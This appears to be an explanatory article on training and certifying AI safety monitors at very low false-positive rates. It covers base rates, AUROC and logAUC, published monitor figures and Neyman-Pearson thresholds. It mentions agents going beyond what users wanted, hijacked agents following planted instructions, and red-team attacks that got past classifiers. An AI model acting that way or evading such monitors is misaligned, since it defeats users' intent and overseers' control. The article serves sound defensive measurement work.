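# Training and certifying AI safety monitors at very low false-positive rates

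## False-positive rates and when one in a million is needed

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that scores what people send to an AI system, what the system writes back, or what it does, and triggers a response when the score is high. The response may be mild, such as handing the request to a weaker model, or severe, such as closing the user's account. Companies that sell access to large language models run monitors over enormous volumes of traffic, almost all of it harmless, so a monitor that wrongly flags a tiny share of harmless cases can still raise far more false flags than correct ones. The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how rare the harm is and on what the company does with a flag. Only some uses of a monitor require a rate as low as one wrong flag per million harmless cases.

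Monitors differ in what they look for. A jailbreak monitor looks for attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop people extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A biological-misuse monitor looks at the subject of a request, whether or not it involves trickery. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers that fire when someone asks Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for certain kinds of biology work, or when the model produces a harmful answer. The two kinds of monitor overlap in practice, since a person who wants a weapon has good reason to try a jailbreak. An agent monitor reads the record of an AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools by itself, and looks for dangerous actions by the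 model rather than the user. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies monitors of both users and agents, and gives sabotaged research as an example of what an agent monitor should catch.

### From a score to a flag

Martin and Roger obtain the score by asking a language model whether a transcript is harmful, allowing only the answers 1 and 0, and taking the probability that the model gives to 1. A probe, which is a small classifier, instead computes a weighted sum of the monitored model's internal activations. The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues propose for production combines the two approaches. For suspicious exchanges, its final score gives a weight of 0.55 to a probe and 0.45 to a separate language model.

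The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags a case. A common way to choose it is to run the monitor over ordinary traffic and adjust the threshold until the monitor flags an acceptable share of that traffic. In several of their experiments, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold at which the monitor would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

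The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Statisticians call it the type I error. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and it belongs to the traffic, whatever monitor the company runs. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly, and one identity ties it to the rest:

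flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is the first term divided by the whole:

precision = prevalence × recall ÷ flag rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for monitors that try to predict an agent's misconduct. It uses this formula to report precision at a stated prevalence, because the mix of cases in a test set rarely resembles the mix in deployment.

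A company can calculate its flag rate from its logs, but to calculate its false-positive rate (FPR) it must also know which flags were wrong. The FPR can never exceed the flag rate divided by (1 − prevalence), so where harm is rare the flag rate serves as an upper bound on the FPR, and usually a close one. The 0.05% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report for their production system is a flag rate. They measured it in shadow deployment, running the monitor on live traffic and recording its flags without acting on them.

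All of these rates also depend on what counts as harmless. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the scope of its rules. Its biology rules deliberately cover dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so a flag on a virologist with no harmful intent may not count as a false positive. The rules at launch also included a safety margin of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. A stricter or looser definition can change the measured FPR substantially even if the monitor stays the same.

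### The base rate

On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with 90% recall catches 90 harmful conversations a day. Its FPR determines how many harmless conversations it also flags.

| FPR | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000,000 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
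| 1 in a million | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 90 | 90% |

When one in a million cases is harmful, a monitor with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.05% raises more than 550 false flags for every correct one, even though that error rate would be excellent in most of machine learning. Better recall barely helps, since perfect recall at the same FPR would raise precision only from 0.18% to 0.20%. As a rule of thumb, half of all flags are correct when the FPR equals prevalence times recall. The target FPR of one in a million comes from this rule, because it makes roughly half of flags correct at that prevalence.

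*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) examines the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are genuine. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the figure is still 58%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it falls to around 2% even at perfect recall, and Axelsson expects that people would by then ignore the alarms. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a detector far more than the ability to recognise attacks. When he compared published results with his requirement, several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

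Axelsson also thought that security officers would learn to ignore alarms if precision was low, even if they had time to check every one. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people lose trust in a device well before half its alarms are false. If the same is true at AI companies, even the 47% in the table is worrying.

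The prevalence in these examples is an assumption, as Axelsson said of his own, and the conclusions depend on it. If 10,000 of the 100 million conversations were harmful, an FPR of 1 in 10,000 would give a precision of 47%. Published figures can mislead for the same reason. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors on AI agents that go rogue, reports a monitor with a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%, and calculates that 60% of its alerts would be correct at "realistic base rates". That calculation uses the share of rogue cases in the test set, 8.1%, which is probably far higher than the rate a company would see in practice. At a prevalence of one in a million, the same monitor would raise nearly 59,000 false alerts for each true one.

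False positives also distort estimates of prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyzes this effect for content that breaks a platform's rules. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labelling model has an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the violations it counts are false. False positives can inflate the estimate many times over, whereas missed violations can lower it only by a bounded amount. In the example of 100 million conversations, a company that treated its 0.05% flag rate as the prevalence of harm would overstate that prevalence about 500-fold.

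### One in a million of what?

An FPR can't be interpreted without its unit. Axelsson's 1,000,000 daily records form 100,000 events of ten records each, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives ten false alarms a day if measured per record and one if measured per event. He treated the choice of unit as an open problem and suggested that different kinds of intrusion might need different units.

The smallest natural unit for a language model is the token, a word or word fragment that the model produces at each step. The monitor of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues scores a response while the model is still writing it, and a single flag blocks everything that follows. If a monitor like this had an FPR of one in a million per token, the chance of at least one false flag in a 1,000-token response could be as high as one in a thousand. Because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, errors bunch together,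 and the true figure may lie anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens partly to keep one stray token from getting a whole exchange flagged.

The risk of a false flag also accumulates over each user's conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags one conversation in a million, someone who holds 1,000 conversations a year, about three a day, has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly flagged that year. At a rate of 0.05% per conversation, 39% of such users would be wrongly flagged at least once a year if errors fell at random. In practice, errors fall repeatedly on people who work in biology or computer security, so fewer users are wrongly flagged, but those users are flagged more often. For decisions about accounts, the false-positive rate should therefore be measured per account-year.

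### Which responses need which rate

The harm from a false positive depends on how the company responds to the flag. The mildest common response is fallback, in which the company sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model answered, and they can switch back, edit the message or report a mistake. Some flags, including those for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, lead to an outright block.

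A flag can also have more serious consequences, such as the loss of an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. If they find a serious enough breach, they ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases further, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

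The table below gives a rough acceptable FPR for each response, assuming that a flag triggers it automatically and that volume is the same 100 million conversations a day. These rates are judgements based on how much harm a wrong response would do, and no company has adopted them as a standard.

| Automatic response | Cost of a wrong flag | Tolerable FPR per conversation | Wrong responses a day |
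|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A somewhat worse answer | About 1% | 1,000,000 |
| Refusal | No answer; the user rephrases or leaves | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Human review | Staff time; a stranger reads a private conversation | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Account ban | Loss of the service, perhaps of work | 1 in a million or lower | 100 or fewer |
| Report to the authorities | A police inquiry into an innocent person | 1 in 100 million or lower | 1 or fewer |

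The entry for human review depends mostly on how many cases the reviewers can read. The last row shows that even one in a million can be far too high. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives a sense of how rare the severest response is. On the example traffic, a monitor with an FPR of one in a million that reported directly to the police would make about 9,200 false reports in a quarter. Any sensible company would have people check the flags first, and the two error rates would then multiply. If reviewers wrongly confirm one false flag in a hundred, the same monitor leads to one wrongful action a day instead of a hundred. Reports of child exploitation are much more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. But OpenAI's detection tools include hash-matching, which compares files with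 fingerprints of known ones, and a match is much stronger evidence than a high score from a classifier.

For the mild responses there is a good case that one in a million is unnecessary, and even wasteful. Let L be the harm that the company averts by acting on one truly harmful conversation, and c the cost of acting on one harmless conversation. Acting on flags does more good than harm when

prevalence × recall × L > (1 − prevalence) × FPR × c

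With the numbers above, an FPR of 0.05% is worth accepting if L is more than about 560 times c, and an FPR of 5% is worth accepting if L is more than about 56,000 times c. If c is the nuisance of a slightly worse answer and L is a real contribution to a biological weapon, L exceeds both thresholds by a wide margin. An FPR of one in a million is worth accepting even when L is barely larger than c. Lowering the FPR also lowers recall unless the monitor itself improves, so a company that insisted on one in a million before allowing a fallback would let attacks through to spare people an inconvenience.

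Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It tuned the safeguards to be cautious, reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and argued that an answer from the weaker fallback model is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". At first it sent almost all biology queries to the fallback model, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks.

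This argument averages the burden of false positives across users, but some users bear far more of it than others. A biologist may hit the fallback on most of a day's work, which makes the model unusable for the job, as Anthropic concedes for professional research and drug development. The argument also assumes that the value of L is right. A fallback averts harm only if the weaker model cannot help the attacker and the attacker cannot rephrase the request until it passes, so the recall that matters is recall against people who are trying to evade the monitor. These limits are reasons to keep lowering the FPR after launch, but they don't make one in a million a requirement for fallbacks. Anthropic applies the same logic on a small scale in its billing, charging for requests blocked before any output only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

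### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It is close to useless for a monitor that must run at a very low FPR, though it is convenient because it requires no choice of threshold and no assumption about prevalence.

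AUROC weights every part of the FPR axis equally, so the range below an FPR of 1 in 1,000 contributes at most 0.001 to the total, and the range below one in a million contributes at most a millionth. A monitor that caught nothing until the FPR reached 1 in 1,000, and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.999. A monitor that recognises half of the harmful cases with no false flags and guesses at random on the rest has an AUROC of only 0.75, but at an FPR of one in a million its recall is 50%, while the first monitor's is zero.

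Those are extreme shapes. A smoother picture comes from supposing that harmless and harmful scores both follow normal distributions with the same variance and different means. AUROC then fixes the whole curve. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

recall = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) )

| AUROC | Recall at FPR 1 in 1,000 | Recall at 1 in 100,000 | Recall at 1 in a million |
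|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 58% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 54% | 35% |
| 0.9999 | 98% | 84% | 69% |

Monitors with almost identical AUROCs differ widely in the last column. Under this model, a monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.99999 to reach 90% recall at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Real scores may not be normally distributed, and they are most likely to depart from normality in the far tail, so the table illustrates the problem but should not be used to convert AUROC to recall.

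Researchers at Anthropic use a measure that looks harder at the low end. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared cheap monitors for bioweapons requests and wanted to know how they behaved at low FPRs. They judged ordinary AUROC unreliable there, and recall at any single FPR too noisy. Their compromise was to plot recall against the logarithm of the FPR, from 0.001 to 0.1, and to take the area under that curve. Martin and Roger use the same measure, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and call it logAUC. With u for the base-10 logarithm of the FPR,

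logAUC = ½ ∫ recall(10ᵘ) du, from u = −3 to u = −1

The logAUC is the average recall over the range of false-positive rates, with equal weight given to the intervals from 0.001 to 0.01 and from 0.01 to 0.1. It is a clear improvement for comparing monitors, but the lowest rate it covers is 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than one in a million. In the normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.999 has a logAUC of about 0.97, but it misses almost two thirds of the harmful cases at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

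## What AI companies' monitors achieve on real traffic

Published rates for deployed monitors range from roughly one alert in tens of thousands of agent runs to a fallback in almost one session in twenty. However, some companies divide by queries and others by sessions or single actions, and most of the figures include both correct and wrong flags. The best-documented figure for monitors that block answers is the 0.05% flag rate reported by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues.

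### Anthropic's jailbreak monitors

Their system is a successor to Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic announced in February 2025 that those classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from the free and Pro tiers of its Claude.ai service. That is about 19 more refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused so many harmless queries that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy.

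The 0.05% figure is based on much more data. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and measured the share of queries it would have refused. A probe that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the system then cleared about 99% of those cases.

In the research paper, the 0.05% is the share of all production traffic that was flagged, harmful queries included. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it an FPR. The summary also calls it an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares the new system's flag rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, which is an increase in refusals. A flag on a request that Claude would have refused anyway adds to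 the flag rate but not to the increase, so the 2025 system's flag rate was probably above 0.38%. The real drop may therefore be larger than 87%, but it is hard to say by how much because the 0.38% is based on only about 19 conversations.

The same paper compares four systems, and its entry for the "last generation" is 0.073%, about a fifth of 0.38%.

| System | Flag rate on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
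|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier reading request and response together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The 0.38% and 0.073% figures describe different monitors. The 0.38% comes from the system that Anthropic measured in 2025, with different thresholds and on different traffic. The 0.073% is the flag rate of a version of the 2025 design that Cunningham and colleagues built for the comparison, with one classifier for what the user writes and another for what the model writes. They set its thresholds so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The production system's flag rate was 0.050%, about a third lower than the rebuilt version's. That reduction is probably a fairer measure of the new design's effect on ordinary users than the 87%.

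The comparison also shows that a threshold set on a public dataset carries over poorly to live traffic. The last-generation system and the single classifier were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but one flagged almost twice as much production traffic as the other. A company that tuned its monitor only on public conversations could easily misjudge its live flag rate by a factor of two or three, even at 0.1%, where a public dataset still contains enough flagged conversations to measure the rate.

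A low flag rate is of little use if attackers get through. Anthropic invited red-teamers to try to break the production system's safeguards, and they made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight.

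The red-teaming result is good evidence that the production system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the two-stage cascade, which had a lower flag rate. Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in the cascade, but they made almost three times as many attempts on it. If the two systems were equally robust, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the production system about half the time. Red-teaming also measures how many hours people need to find a vulnerability, not recall. Measuring recall would require a known set of harmful queries that resembles what real attackers send.

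### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's newer models show how widening the rules affects these rates. At the June launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported a fallback rate of under 5% of sessions, which includes both correct and incorrect flags. The rate also covers far more than weapons: cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

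The 5% of sessions can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests, because a session contains many requests. If each session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, or five times the jailbreak monitor's flag rate. The actual rate per request depends on session length and on how heavily fallbacks are concentrated among specialists such as biologists.

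The June figure soon went out of date when Anthropic suspended access to the model and then restored it with a new classifier. Montti (2026) wrote on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, that the new classifier could cause false positives.

In its own testing, Anthropic measured an 85% fall in biology fallbacks after the update of 7 August. The new overall fallback rate can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on what share of fallbacks came from biology. If biology had accounted for half of a 5% overall rate, the total would have fallen to about 2.9%, compared with about 4.6% if it had accounted for a tenth.

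Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* also attributes a 60% reduction to the company. Like the August figure, this one is relative, but it covers a different subject, so the two should not be multiplied together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release describes the change only as "significantly fewer" false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and adds that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

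The system card also explains one of the tests behind the claim. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model as a grader to pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching a known flaw or responding to a break-in. It then compared how many of these sessions each model's safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. This is a false-positive rate, unlike a fallback rate, because the denominator contains only sessions that the grader judged harmless. But it covers the hardest kind of harmless traffic, so it will be much higher than the rate over everything people ask, and the grader's mistakes also affect it.

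Part of the improvement comes from a change of rules. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Fable 5.1 therefore allows some requests that Fable 5 blocked by design. That may well be the right decision, but a rule change like this can reduce fallbacks without making the classifier any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, so fewer fallbacks don't necessarily mean a lower FPR under fixed rules.

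None of these reductions shows what happened to recall. If the June classifier had produced 100,000 biology fallbacks, ten of them on real attempts to get help with a weapon, an update that left 15,000 fallbacks would be an 85% reduction whether it still caught all ten attempts or none. Harmful requests are so rare that catching or missing them barely changes the fallback rate. Anthropic checked that the retrained biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't quantify recall.

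More evidence is available for cybersecurity. Anthropic measured the share of harmful examples that each model's safeguards flag, and found that the Fable 5.1 classifiers reach the test's ceiling. This rules out a large loss of recall on examples of that kind, but the test can't detect a small loss and doesn't measure recall when people disguise their requests. Anthropic tests disguised attempts separately, and reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

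Commercial pressure is a reason to watch recall closely while these false-positive rates fall. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) treats updates that address customers' concerns as part of the new way to release a model. Customers immediately notice a needless fallback but not an attack that the monitor missed, which the company may not notice either, so outside pressure is almost entirely to lower the false-positive rate.

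The figures from June to September may not apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The product page for its less restricted counterpart, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives most of the Fable scores with safeguards on, so those scores already reflect any fallbacks during the tests. They are useful to a buyer, but they don't measure the fallback rate on real traffic.

### A monitor that looks for misuse afterwards

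Some monitors can decide after the user sees the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system asks Claude whether the conversation it just had involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, at an FPR of 1%, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority.

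Unusually, this result includes both recall and FPR, but both need careful interpretation. The 78% recall measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier misses. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which shows that such gaps exist. An FPR of 1% is 10,000 times one in a million and would produce far more false flags than people could read. That rate is suitable only for a monitor that ranks conversations for further checks, so the priority score matters as much as the flag.

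### Monitors of AI agents

Agent monitors judge actions, and an agent may take hundreds in one task. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an FPR of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from the company's own employees' use, or about 40 wrong blocks. The classifier's first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%.

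At 0.4% per action, the chance of at least one wrong block over 100 checked actions would be 33% if errors were independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate in the same general range at Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. That figure counts all denials, some of which were presumably correct.

A 0.4% false-positive rate is tolerable in auto mode because a wrongly blocked agent receives a reason for the denial and usually finds another way to do the job. The system returns the decision to the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic notes that the same rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if each denial ended the session.

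Auto mode's low FPR reduces its recall. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it deserves credit for collecting real cases at all, since an agent has to attempt something dangerous in an ordinary session and someone has to notice.

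Larger tests have to plant dangerous commands. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The monitor therefore does much better than an inattentive person, which is the relevant comparison for users who approve 97% of requests.

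Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier, and then strengthened it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The August post doesn't include an updated FPR, so it's unclear whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless actions. For Fable 5, Anthropic left out recall instead, reporting only that there were fewer fallbacks in biology.

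OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produces alerts far less often. In March 2026, the company reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of trajectories, which are full records of an agent's work on a task. The alert rate is between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 trajectories. If a trajectory contains 100 actions, the rate is between one in two million and one in ten million actions.

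The OpenAI figure shows that a monitor can run over tens of millions of agent records and raise few enough alerts for people to read. It is weaker evidence that monitors can reach a false-positive rate of one in a million, for three reasons. Some of the alerts came from deliberate tests in which staff tried to make an agent misbehave, so the count reflects neither the natural rate of misconduct nor the monitor's errors alone. The traffic came from inside the company, where the work is more uniform than what the public sends. The alert count also gives no information about recall, since a monitor that never raised an alert would have a false-positive rate of zero.

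### Research benchmarks

Researchers usually test monitors at much higher false-positive rates than companies can accept. A benchmark for misuse monitors published in October 2026 allows an FPR of 10%, and the *StepShield* monitor has an FPR of 5.6%. Results at such rates may rank monitors correctly, but they are weak evidence of which monitor would do best at 0.05%, where performance depends on the strangest one in 2,000 harmless cases.

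A hijacked agent is one that has started following instructions that an attacker planted, for example in a web page the agent read. A study of detectors for hijacked agents found an apparently respectable AUROC of 0.88, yet at a prevalence of 2% there were 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of about 8%. Even 2% is a generous assumption for agents in ordinary use. The 12-to-1 ratio implies an FPR about a quarter as large as the recall, so if one case in a million were harmful, the same detector would raise about 245,000 false alerts for each true one.

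The high budgets also have a practical cause. A test set with 1,000 harmless cases can't measure any FPR between zero and 0.1%, and raising no false alarms on a small set is only weak evidence that a monitor's FPR is low. Anthropic tested a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons on hundreds of synthetic cases, generated from example prompts supplied by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the cases were harmful, so the number of harmless ones was small. Even with 200 harmless cases, a monitor with a true FPR of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

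The people who write synthetic cases also decide in advance what harmless traffic looks like, and real users send things those writers didn't think to include. Anthropic described its nuclear results as preliminary, and finding no false positives on such a test is best read as a reason to try the monitor on live traffic.

### The distance to one in a million

Converting the absolute rates to a common scale makes the differences easier to see, as long as the units stay attached.

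| Monitor | Kind of rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal coding agents | Flag rate, moderate alerts | 10 to 50 trajectories |
| Anthropic, jailbreak monitor | Flag rate | 500 queries |
| Claude Code auto mode | FPR | 4,000 actions |
| Fable 5 self-assessment | FPR at the reported setting | 10,000 conversations |
| Fable 5 safeguards at launch | Fallback rate | Under 50,000 sessions |

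The lowest flag rate so far for a monitor that blocks answers to the public is 0.05% of queries, which is 500 times one in a million. Correct flags can't explain the difference. For the true FPR to be one in a million at that flag rate, 499 of every 500 flags would have to be right, and about one query in 2,000 would have to be a real attempt to get help with a weapon. That is implausible for ordinary chatbot traffic. The gap is probably wider per conversation, since a conversation with ten queries has ten chances of a wrong flag.

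Anthropic could reach a false-positive rate (FPR) of one in a million just by raising the threshold, but the monitor would then miss much of what it now catches. If scores followed the normal model used above for AUROC, a monitor with 90% recall at an FPR of 0.05% would have only 43% recall at one in a million.

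## Neyman-Pearson classification and the choice of threshold

A company can set its monitor's threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false-positive rate on similar traffic is at most one in a million. It needs about three million harmless conversations not used in training, and it must set the threshold higher than the level that would flag one in a million of them. The method comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that caps the rate of one kind of error and then minimizes the other.

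### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

For a monitor, the Neyman-Pearson problem is to decide which cases to flag so as to

maximise recall, subject to FPR ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. Researchers did not apply it to classification until the 21st century, according to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021).

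The solution is a likelihood-ratio test. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of case x in harmless traffic and f₁(x) its density in harmful traffic. The best monitor flags x when

f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x) > C

with the cut-off C chosen so that the FPR equals α. To see why, call this monitor A and compare it with any other monitor B whose FPR is at most α. Let A(x) be 1 if A flags x and 0 if it doesn't, and define B(x) in the same way. Then for every x,

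(A(x) − B(x)) × (f₁(x) − C·f₀(x)) ≥ 0

When the second factor is positive, A flags the case, so the first factor can't be negative. When the second factor is zero or negative, A does not flag the case, so the first factor can't be positive. Adding up over all cases gives

recall of A − recall of B ≥ C × (FPR of A − FPR of B) ≥ 0

so B can't have higher recall than A.

Nobody knows f₀ and f₁ for conversations with a language model. The lemma is still useful, because any score that ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio gives the same flags once the threshold is set. Building a monitor therefore involves training a score that ranks cases well and, as a separate step, choosing a threshold that keeps the FPR below α.

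### Other ways to weigh the two errors

Most classifiers minimise total error, the share of all cases they get wrong. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) reviews this aim along with minimising a cost-weighted error and solving the Neyman-Pearson problem. All three aims lead to a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but the thresholds are very different.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give an example in which scores follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. In a monitor's terms, harmless cases have a mean score of 0 and harmful cases a mean of 2. If the two kinds are equally common, a threshold of 1 minimizes total error and gives an FPR of 16%. Limiting the FPR to 5% raises the threshold to 1.65.

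Now suppose that only one case in a million is harmful. Minimising total error means flagging a case only when it is more likely harmful than not, which requires a likelihood ratio of about a million. The threshold rises to 7.9 and recall falls to about two in a billion. Total error is a poor objective here, since a monitor that never flags anything already has a total error of one in a million. Limiting the FPR to one in a million instead puts the threshold at 4.75. Recall is then 0.3%, which is still poor because the two distributions overlap so much, but is more than a million times higher than when minimising total error. However, a case just above this lower threshold has only about a one in 550 chance of being harmful.

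Cost weighting is a more serious rival. With L for the harm that a correct flag averts and c for the cost of a wrong one, as before, the cost-weighted monitor flags a case when

f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x) > (1 − prevalence) × c ÷ (prevalence × L)

If L is 10,000 times c and one case in a million is harmful, the cost-weighted cut-off is about 100. The Neyman-Pearson rule would give the same monitor for some choice of α. But if prevalence fell to one in ten million, the cost-weighted cut-off would rise to about 1,000, while the Neyman-Pearson cut-off would not change.

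A company that knew L, c and the prevalence should weight errors by their cost. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, argue that the Neyman-Pearson approach is more natural when people can't agree on costs or find it morally unacceptable to set them. This applies to requests for help with a biological weapon, whose prevalence is also uncertain. But the company still has to choose α, and if it does so by asking how many users it is willing to inconvenience, it has made a rough judgement about costs anyway.

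Another way to solve the Neyman-Pearson problem is to search for suitable costs, as *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HNPclassifier* that this approach doesn't guarantee with high probability that the error stays below the limit.

### Why matching the target on held-out data fails

The obvious way to set the threshold is to score harmless cases held out of training and choose the lowest threshold at which the monitor flags no more than a share α of them. Tong, Feng and Li tested this rule on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, with α at 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five subsets of the data, did no better.

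The rule fails because the held-out cases are only a sample. If they include fewer high-scoring cases than usual, the threshold comes out too low and the true FPR is above α. This happens about half the time. For example, if α is one in a million and there are 10 million held-out cases, the rule lets ten of them score above the threshold, and the true FPR exceeds α 58% of the time.

Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, states more generally that no learned classifier that converges on the ideal one as data accumulate is guaranteed to meet the false-positive limit with finite data. The ideal threshold gives a false-positive rate exactly at the limit, so a threshold that is converging on it will sometimes give a rate above the limit. A designer can therefore aim either to meet the limit on average or to meet it with a stated high probability.

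Setting the threshold on the training data makes the problem worse, because the classifier has already adapted to those cases. Huang simulated linear classifiers meant to classify 95% of the priority class correctly. They reached 95% on their training data but averaged less than that on new data. Neural networks can be much further off. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* that leading networks classifying molecules as harmful or safe could exceed the intended error limit in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high.

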